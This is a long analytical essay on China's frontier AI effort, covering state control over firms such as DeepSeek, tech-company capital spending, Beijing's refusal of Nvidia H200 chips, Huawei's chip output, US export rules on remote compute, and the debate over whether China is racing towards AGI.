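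In July 2026 ChinaTalk wrote that the government didn't appear to monitor new models for cyber or biological dangers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out without apparent close scrutiny. But developers regularly talk informally with regulators, and ChinaTalk expected a company with a dangerous model to seek approval privately before releasing it.

ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about how likely the state would be to keep a model for itself once a Chinese company built a true equal of Mythos. One put the chance at 15%, because he thought Xi had learned from the technology crackdown that the state can't reliably produce such breakthroughs. Another put it at 45%. She pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme, and argued that a model would be easier to hide than a factory. These are guesses, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders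 know about when officials would stop encouraging a company and take control.

The state has given clearer orders about ownership. In April 2026 the NDRC told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved abroad. In June the authorities tightened control over foreign deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. They also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left the country had broken export law. At the commerce ministry's talks, officials discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who can invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

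If the state could undo an American company's purchase of a start-up that had already left China, a founder who stayed in Beijing or Hangzhou can't expect to sell to a foreign buyer without permission. This also makes state money more attractive, because founders with fewer foreign investors to choose from depend more on Chinese ones, many of which are state funds and banks.

### Who controls DeepSeek?

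DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against the view that Beijing directs frontier AI development. Its parent company, High-Flyer, funded all its work up to the release of R1, which put Chinese models at the global frontier. Singer and Sheehan describe China's leaders as seemingly surprised by this success, which suggests they had not ordered it.

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* lists the main investors and their terms:

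| Investor | Billion yuan | Voting rights | Five-year lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Yes | Not reported |
| Tencent | 10 | No | Yes |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | No | Yes |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | About 3 each | No | Yes |
| National AI fund | About 1 | Yes | No |

The state fund invested in DeepSeek itself, while the commercial investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. Reuters could not independently verify the details, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang held nearly 90% of the company before the round and kept control of it afterward. CIW puts his control at roughly 84%.

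The state got better terms than Tencent, but only a tiny stake. Investors valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, so the fund's roughly $150 million bought about 0.3% of it. If votes are proportional to shares, Liang can easily outvote the fund. Mint reports that the fund at one point planned to lead the round. It ended up providing about 2% of the money, which suggests that Beijing could not dictate the terms.

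Liang was in a strong position because he didn't need the money to survive. CIW thinks he raised it mainly to keep his staff, after one important researcher left for Xiaomi and another for ByteDance. Once investors have valued a company, it can offer employees share options with a clear price.

The state's share has probably grown since then. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October 2026, from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) reports that Tencent and CATL backed this round too. The new state investors' influence depends largely on whether they received votes, as the national fund did, or had to accept the same terms as Tencent.

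DeepSeek also does some of what Beijing wants without a shareholder requiring it. It has helped Huawei and other Chinese companies make their chips better at running powerful models, and its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Beijing wants Huawei to replace Nvidia. Liang needs chips that Washington can't cut off, so he has good reason to help Huawei even if no official asks him to.

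Shared interests explain DeepSeek better than command does. Liang was pursuing AGI before the leadership noticed him, and his work also gives Beijing prestige, cheap models and better software for Chinese chips. The state steers companies with funds, loans and free computing power, which reward them for moving in a direction officials like. It uses command mostly when a company's interests conflict with its own. The order to Meta suggests that officials would stop Liang from selling DeepSeek to an American company, however few shares the state held.

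## Do money, chips and computing power go to frontier models?

Some of the money, chips and computing power goes to frontier models, but the companies don't publish how much. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have steeply raised their spending on data centres and chips in 2026, and by the autumn two of them were spending more cash than they earned. All three companies use the same equipment to train models, run office assistants, rank videos and serve cloud customers. Beijing has kept out most of the American chips that would have strengthened Chinese models soonest.

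### Three companies against four

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $725 billion of capex for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The table shows what the three biggest Chinese spenders reported or were said to be planning, with yuan converted at about 7.1 to the dollar for 2025 and 6.7 for 2026.

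| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 79 billion yuan ($11 billion) | About 248 billion yuan ($37 billion) |
| Alibaba | 126 billion yuan ($18 billion), for April 2025 to March 2026 | About 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) |
| ByteDance | About $25 billion | $30–70 billion |
| Total | About $54 billion | $97–137 billion |

On these figures, the three Chinese companies together will spend between 13% and 19% of what the four American companies planned. The American companies average about $181 billion each, which is more than the three Chinese companies combined.

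The 2026 column includes estimates. Tencent spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of the year and 81.4 billion in the third quarter (The Business Times, *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, 2026). Its managers told investors to expect a similar fourth quarter. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan between April and June (Business Standard, *Alibaba's quarterly revenue up 9%, misses adjusted profit due to AI spend*) and 50.5 billion between July and September (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). The full-year estimate for Alibaba assumes that the last quarter matches the third and that the first was about 28 billion yuan, roughly what its published growth rates imply.

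The range is wide mainly because of ByteDance, a private company whose reported spending varies by source. In January, Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) described a preliminary budget of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) as a significant increase on 2025. But The Straits Times puts 2025 spending at $25 billion, so the two figures can't cover the same spending. By May the plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, or to 400 to 500 billion, according to one of The Straits Times' sources. ByteDance has also discussed spending about $100 billion in 2027 if business is good.

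Headline totals may exaggerate the spending gap, because data centres cost much less to build in China. Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, told The Straits Times that the gap narrows after adjusting for local costs. Buildings are cheaper in China, but Chinese companies often pay more than American ones for the best chips, when they can get them at all. Part of ByteDance's spending increase also just covers higher memory chip prices.

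Tencent's figures show that chip supply affects these totals. Its capex in the third quarter of 2025 was 13 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier, according to Tencent (2025). The company said at the time that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business. A year later it spent more than six times as much. Some of the increase must reflect greater ambition, but some probably reflects Tencent being able to buy more chips.

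AI spending has begun to strain the companies' finances. Tencent went from having 102 billion yuan more in cash than it owed in September 2025 to owing 13.7 billion yuan more than it had a year later, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Alibaba's operations and investments used up 34.5 billion yuan in one quarter, and in August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing. ByteDance's profit fell slightly to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

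Companies don't usually spend this much cash just to follow a fashion, so their managers evidently believe in AI as a business. But Tencent expects its capital spending to stay near the current level through 2027 and then gradually decline. It seems to be equipping itself for a large new market, since a company that expected computing power to become more and more decisive would be less likely to plan for a decline.

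### What are the companies buying it for?

Tencent comes closest to giving a breakdown. It has prepaid suppliers for a lot of computing power, and The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) lists four uses for it: improving the company's Hy models, running its assistant WorkBuddy, adding AI to other products, and renting it to cloud customers. Only the first could be frontier training, and Tencent doesn't say how much of the computing power goes to it.

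WorkBuddy alone needs a lot of chips. More than 10 million people use it every day, and together they use over 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That is about 10 million tokens per person per day, far more than anyone could read. The number is so high because WorkBuddy is an agent, which works in many small steps and often rereads the same documents at each one.

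ByteDance meant to spend about half of its original 160 billion yuan on advanced chips. According to Tech Digest, these would power the recommendation systems of TikTok and Douyin as well as generative AI. Recommendation is a very profitable form of AI, but improving it doesn't bring AGI closer.

The types of chip that Chinese companies are buying also suggest that much of the new money is for inference, which means running finished models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. These cards are weak enough for American law to allow their export. ByteDance has also agreed to buy millions of Qualcomm chips for its AI agents. Companies can use hardware like this for inference, but they would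 want stronger chips to train the largest models.

Some of the computing power outside a company's own research still goes to frontier models, though. Alibaba supplies cloud computing to Moonshot, so when Moonshot trains a new Kimi model on machines rented from Alibaba, Alibaba records a cloud sale. Companies can also move chips from one job to another. Tencent used to keep most of its scarce AI chips for its own use, but in 2026 it rented more of them out.

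Capital spending can show that a company is serious about AI, but not that it is pursuing AGI, because the same data centre could serve AGI research or other AI work, and probably serves both.

### Why did Beijing turn away Nvidia's chips?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip from its previous generation, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. On 15 January 2026 the American government stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began reviewing applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

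Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarises the licences' conditions. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to US customers, and the sales could not reduce American supply. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied as they passed through the country.

Chinese companies had still ordered more than two million Nvidia H200s at around $27,000 each, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. That comes to about $54 billion, close to what Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance spent on all their capital equipment in 2025. Nvidia had only 700,000 H200s in stock.

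In the same week that Washington formally cleared sales of H200s to China, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. Chinese officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless they had to. One person said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

In practice, the policy was less absolute than that. In December, officials considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, they discussed exceptions for research conducted with universities. By July, according to an Information report cited by CNA, officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to import limited numbers of H200s for training.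 Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

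Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 per chip, that would be roughly 89,000 chips. The number in use in Chinese data centres could be lower, because the total includes the related products and some of the chips could still be in a Hong Kong warehouse.

Prices on the unofficial market show how much Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources.

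### Better models now, or Chinese chips later?

Beijing's choice holds back Chinese AI companies, which could train stronger models within months if they could import every H200 they wanted. But with unrestricted imports, they would buy fewer chips from Huawei, which needs the income to improve its factories and needs programmers to write software for its chips. If Washington later cut off supplies again, China would be no closer to replacing Nvidia's chips.

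The July arrangement is a compromise. Companies may use a small number of Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but must use Chinese chips for inference, where demand is larger and Chinese chips are good enough. Tencent's plans already follow this pattern. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, told investors that the cloud services behind most of its growth could all run on domestic chips.

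There is also some pressure behind the policy. According to UDN, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science, told big users of AI chips that anyone who refused to use Chinese ones was a traitor. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Ding and other officials apparently took that as an insult, and the stated aim of keeping China dependent was also a fairly good reason to refuse the chips.

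The refusal shows that Beijing was willing to accept weaker models for a while. Leaving 600,000 H200s in a warehouse would have been very strange if Chinese leaders had believed that superintelligence would arrive within two or three years and that computing power would determine who built it. They would have had more reason to bring in every chip they could and worry about Huawei later.

But the decision doesn't show that the leaders dismiss AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 might choose the same policy, because China would need its own chips for most of the race to build it. Officials may also have been bargaining. In January, TradingPedia's sources couldn't tell whether Beijing wanted to block the chip, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington. If the government feared a sudden cut-off, that fear would have seemed justified by November, when the shipments stopped.

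### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei planned to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN. About half would be from its newest series, the Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Demand still far exceeded supply.

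Chip counts can mislead, because Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The first of Huawei's two main problems is manufacturing. Export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore makes Huawei's processors with older equipment that has to print the same layer several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. Analysts cited by UDN think China will need at least ten years to match today's machines, and the most pessimistic say 50.

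The other limit is memory, which Epoch AI considers the tighter one for now. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data, so manufacturers place stacks of very fast high-bandwidth memory beside it. Without enough of it, even a fast processor has to wait for data. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was expected to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that this would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips, The Decoder reported in 2025.

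Epoch AI thinks Huawei could ship 1.5 million chips because it supplements Chinese high-bandwidth memory with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is more hopeful. He reportedly told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind American ones, that the hardware and software are fine, and that the main problem from 2026 to 2028 is making enough chips. He expects the shortage to ease considerably within about five years. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced silicon wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. That target is extremely ambitious for an industry without the best chipmaking machines.

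DeepSeek's V4 model already runs on Huawei chips. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered it within hours, and Tom's Hardware reports that the price of Huawei's 950PR chip rose by about 20% as buyers rushed to get it. But the 950PR is better at running models than at training them, and Huawei scheduled its training version, the 950DT, for the last quarter of the year. V4's success on Huawei hardware is therefore much better evidence that the company's chips can run models than that they can train them.

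### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips they can't import by renting them in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle and Google, and that much of Malaysia's rapid data-centre growth served Chinese companies. ByteDance later planned a $25 billion project in Thailand, among others. Some of its capital spending therefore pays for computing power outside China, which Beijing's import rules don't affect.

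In November 2026 Washington moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced American chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule adds up the capacity of linked sites, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its rentals among them. It also covers firms that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

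The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is fewer than China's industry ministry asked for in a single cluster in 2023.

The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, so TikTok can keep using American chips in Malaysia to choose videos. But ByteDance's supplier would need a licence before ByteDance could train a large model there. The American government therefore separates frontier AI from other AI, which the companies don't do in their accounts.

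Tencent said within days that its next Hunyuan model might take longer to develop because Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power. The explanation is plausible, though Tencent was speaking to investors and had some reason to blame Washington rather than itself for a late model. cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* reports that investors had also grown more doubtful that Alibaba could train its next generation of models.

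### Computing power in the provinces

China's domestic computing power is spread widely. Since 2022 a national scheme called "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) has steered data centres towards eight hub regions, several of them in inland provinces with cheap land and electricity. After ChatGPT appeared, many cities built their own AI computing centres, often small ones like Wuhan's.

Some of these centres found few customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many stood unused, and that Chinese media had put the idle share of new capacity as high as 80%. That figure is old and hard to check, but Xi's warning in January 2026 against building infrastructure too far ahead of need suggests the waste worried people in Beijing.

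China can have idle data centres and a shortage of computing power at once, because an idle centre in Gansu with a thousand older chips is little use to a company that needs 20,000 new ones in the same building. When many chips train one model, each does part of the job, and they have to combine their results every few seconds before any of them can continue. Ten centres in ten cities can't easily do this, since the fastest chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from far away. Chips from different makers also need different software.

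Pooling works better for smaller jobs. A hospital's request to summarise a patient's notes can go to whichever centre has a free machine, and a slight delay hardly matters. In 2025 the industry ministry set out to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028. This could put many idle machines to use and help AI Plus, but it would do much less for a laboratory that wants to train a frontier model.

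The size of China's largest training cluster in 2026 is not publicly known. Companies announce their spending but seldom say how many chips they have connected in one place. A batch of 10,000 H200s would make a substantial cluster, though only a tenth the size of the American ones of early 2025. In September 2025, Huawei announced a system designed to link more than 500,000 of its chips, due for sale in late 2026. One full-sized system would need a number of chips equal to two-thirds of the Ascend 950s Huawei planned to make that year, so it is unlikely that anyone will have one soon.

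### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the spending would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, trailed the best models of any kind by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

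The best-known Chinese models of the year are DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Their makers and admirers compare them with the best American models, but the result depends on the task. Zhipu's own scores for GLM-5.3 could support the claim that China has caught up with Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but not at exploiting them.

A gap in months is also easy to misread, because it can stay the same while the difference in ability grows. Suppose an American model scores 60 on a test in January and a Chinese model scores 60 in May, when the best American model scores 70. The Chinese model is four months and 10 points behind. If American progress then doubles in speed, a Chinese company that stays four months behind will be 20 points behind.

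Comparing public release dates can also make Chinese companies look closer to their American rivals than they are. American laboratories may test models for months before announcing them or, as with Mythos, limit who can use them, while a Chinese start-up that wants attention has good reason to publish quickly. An estimate based only on open-weight models, however, can understate Chinese progress, because it leaves out any stronger models that Alibaba or ByteDance keep closed.

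Test scores can overstate a model's ability too, because companies know which tests people watch and can train for them. A developer can also train its model on answers from a stronger American one, a practice called distillation, and get good results for much less than the original cost. Some American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. A model trained this way will tend to stay a few months behind, because the stronger model has to exist first.

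That helps explain how companies with less than a fifth of the money can be only four to seven months behind. Following is cheaper than leading because the follower already knows which ideas work. American companies also spend most of their extra billions on equipment that serves customers or won't be ready until later. Test scores don't measure how many users a company can serve, so a Chinese model might match an American one on a test even if its developer has too few chips to run it for a hundred million people, or to run thousands of copies of it as researchers.

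Test scores also take time to reflect spending. A company has to install its chips, try out ideas on them and train a model before anyone can test it, so spending in 2026 contributed little to the models that Epoch AI and the British institute compared in the middle of that year. Those models also predate the American rule on renting chips abroad. Models released in 2027 will be the first to reflect both the 81 billion yuan that Tencent spent in one quarter and the loss of the rented chips it had hoped to train on.

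## Is China racing towards AGI?

Chinese AI companies are trying to catch up with the leading American ones, and the state helps them. There is much less evidence that China's leaders are racing to reach AGI before the United States. Analysts who seem to disagree about whether China is racing are often talking about different groups, some about the Politburo and others about companies like DeepSeek or Moonshot.

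"Race" can mean two things here. It can mean an ongoing competition, like that between carmakers trying to outsell each other. It can also mean a contest to reach a goal first, as when the United States believed it was racing Germany to build an atomic bomb that might win the war. China's leaders openly treat AI as the first kind of race. The dispute is over whether they also think the first country to build AGI might gain a decisive advantage.

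### The case that China wants growth, not AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in September 2025 that China isn't racing. Their article, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, rests on four premises:

1. Most of the government's influential advisers think today's methods are a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it.
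2. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it.
3. They want innovation to replace cheap exports as the source of growth, and they promote AI adoption for that purpose.
4. Nobody has seen signs of a huge state investment in AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

They conclude that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the fear of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

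ChinaTalk's Skeptic had reached a similar view a few months earlier, and ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. One of the Skeptic's arguments was that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across many small sites. The Skeptic reasoned that if investors had been convinced AGI was near, somebody would have tried to gather the chips in one place.

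The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Washington has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, because private companies are doing the work with their investors' money. By that test, Washington isn't racing. Beijing could also leave the work to its companies and support them.

The Skeptic's argument about translation relies on the 2023 *People's Daily* article that contrasted general AI with specialised AI. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes more of that article, including a line that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can generalise as people do. The Party press evidently knew the idea of human-like AI by 2023, so the article is weaker evidence for the modest translation than the contrast alone suggests. It still gives that translation some support, because its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it knows to a new task,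 and a good chatbot already does some of that.

### The case that AGI is already the goal

Matthew Johnson made the opposite argument for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. His premises are roughly these:

1. Since 2017 the Party's definition of "new-generation AI" has included general AI.
2. State bodies have acted on it. In April 2025, for example, Shanghai invited work on general AI in five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.
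3. Adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption brings revenue and public approval, while research gives the Party control over the technology.
4. A plan that stresses adoption is therefore no sign that the Party is indifferent to AGI.

I think the last step is right. A company with paying customers can afford more research, and a government can want both. But this only removes an argument against AGI being the goal. To show that it *is* the goal, Johnson has to rely on official texts, and he reads some of them too generously.

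For example, at a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) with models for particular industries. Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. Nine months later, the Five-Year Plan mentioned general large models separately from general AI, so the phrase doesn't mean AGI. Johnson also treats the AI Plus adoption targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI", although smart home appliances count towards them. He cites Alibaba's Eddie Wu on superintelligence as a sign of what the "Party-state" believes, but Wu was speaking for a company that sells cloud services.

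Johnson expected more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The Five-Year Plan partly supports his prediction because it includes general AI, but it only calls for officials to explore general AI and examine the case for very large computing clusters.

### Did analysts mistake adoption for a lack of ambition?

In the summer of 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised many Americans. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said people had thought the United States was pulling further ahead until these models showed otherwise. An article in The Wire China blamed the surprise on analysts who had taken Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled".

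Those analysts were wrong to infer the companies' ambitions from the government's documents. AI Plus contains instructions for ministries and provinces, and Moonshot's researchers don't need permission under it to train a bigger model. Qian makes a related point about self-improving AI. Companies automate their own coding because it saves work, whatever they believe about AGI, so official language is a poor guide to what they are building.

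In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute called himself an outlier for thinking Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. He added that these firms see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then build on the results.

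A Chinese company can get close to the front without being able to stay there, as Kimi K3's ranking illustrates. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth as rivals released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The Wire China's correction is fair about companies, but it is little evidence of what China's leaders think. We can't infer from Kimi K3 whether Xi expects superintelligence soon or has ever thought about it.

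A company can match the frontier without pursuing AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots. Moonshot, for instance, trained a model to work with very low-precision numbers, which take up less memory, so the model can run on fewer chips. That is useful both to a company that wants AGI and can't buy enough chips and to one that wants cheap customer service.

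### Who says China is racing?

The loudest claims that China is racing towards AGI come from American companies and officials, most of whom want something the claim would help them get.

ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI as saying that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the State Council's 2017 plan, which aimed for leadership in AI and contained little about AGI. The Wire China notes that American AI companies have used the threat of China to argue for more energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI has said that "America loses" if such requests are not met.

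Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. It said that frontier AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, that China was trying to catch up, and that the United States needed strong export controls. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that December that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, argued that democracies must lead.

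Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, so it would gain if they had fewer chips. But it also gave up some business in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese ones. This suggests that its concern isn't only commercial.

Anthropic's argument also doesn't require China's leaders to want AGI. If Chinese companies stay a few months behind, the Party could have AGI soon after the Americans do without having raced for it. This makes it harder to use AI Plus to refute the case for export controls. Critics still think Anthropic is too sure of its premises. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's papers to religious doctrine and accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence.

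Government officials use stronger language. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned of an "AI arms race". According to Matt Sheehan, whom Thompson also interviewed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Burgum's department manages energy production on federal land, and Bessent negotiates with China over trade, so a Chinese threat is useful to both. Several commissions and think tanks have gone further and called for an AGI Manhattan Project, whose cost would be much easier for a government to justify if it had a rival.

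People who say China is racing towards AGI could be right even though they have something to gain from the claim. But much of the evidence for a race concerns China's resources rather than its leaders' intentions. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several popular examples. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Some Chinese scientists return home from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

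A *Foreign Policy* article, republished in Russian by Minval Politika, describes an earlier mistake of this kind. In 1957, the US Air Force wrongly predicted from the capacity of Soviet factories that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960.

### Does the first to reach AGI win?

Bessent's fear depends on what security specialists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist the country that has it. A country that doesn't expect such an advantage has less reason to race. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China one, and says nuclear security specialists find the claim hard to accept. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors would copy AGI, as the Soviet Union copied the bomb, ending America's nuclear monopoly after four years.

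The Asia Society's argument works only if AI progress is slow enough for others to copy the leader. If AI began improving itself very quickly, four years might be more than enough for the leader to get too far ahead to be caught.

Many people in Chinese AI seem to think that China could catch up if someone else reached AGI first. At the January 2026 summit in Beijing, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that once someone shows that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly replicate it and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Chan sees a similar attitude in policy. AI Plus resembles the Internet Plus programme of 2015, and the internet was not a race that any one country won. An official with this view could expect AGI and still see no need to reach it first.

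### What does Beijing gain by denying it?

China's government has good reasons to play down a race even if it is in one. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, says that Chinese contacts at the Shanghai AI conference most often asked for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this themselves. The contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Washington would be less likely to agree to these requests if it thought China was racing towards superintelligence.

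Beijing also wants influence over international rules for AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy was among them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the organization as part of an effort to govern how the world uses AI as Chinese models catch up. China is offering training and cooperation to poorer countries, which might be more suspicious if it also announced a race for a decisive weapon.

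Chinese assurances that there is no race are weak evidence. Decisions that require a sacrifice from Beijing are better evidence, such as turning away Nvidia chips that Chinese companies wanted. Beijing also doesn't deny that it is competing. The minister of state security, writing in an official magazine for Chinese readers, called AI the main battlefield of global technology competition.

Analysts who reject the idea of a race often favor a particular policy too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call in their article for the United States to cooperate with China on AI risks. That is a reason to check their evidence, as it is with Amodei's.

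### Has China's AI gone "off course"?

In October 2026, the Party press responded to a complaint inside China that Americans were using AI to build the future while China wasted it on soap operas.

The complaint began with COL Group, a digital-content company that makes AI-generated dramas. On 3 June it told investors that short dramas and video generation used 55% of the AI tokens consumed in China, and software development 15%. Bloggers found the figures in October and compared them with a claim that Americans spent 58% of their tokens on coding, research and business automation. Global Times' *Are AI-generated short dramas a waste of computing power?* found no authoritative source for the American figure.

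The comparison touched on an old worry. In 1933 the writer Lu Xun complained that foreigners used gunpowder to make bullets while China used it to make firecrackers. Commentators now made the same complaint about China's use of AI.

The 55% figure is doubtful. ByteDance, whose Seedance model dominates AI drama production, said only about 10% of its computing power went to training and running video models, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chinese companies released about 430,000 very short serials in the first eight months of 2026. Qian estimates in *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* that even if AI made all of them, each ran for 200 minutes, and their makers threw away nine-tenths of the footage, the dramas would have used only 7.4% of China's tokens.

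Other kinds of video could raise video's share of tokens considerably. An executive at a company that sells tokens thought more than half went to video. But a five-second clip uses roughly 100,000 tokens, about as many as 200 chatbot answers, so a country could use most of its tokens for video and still do plenty of serious research.

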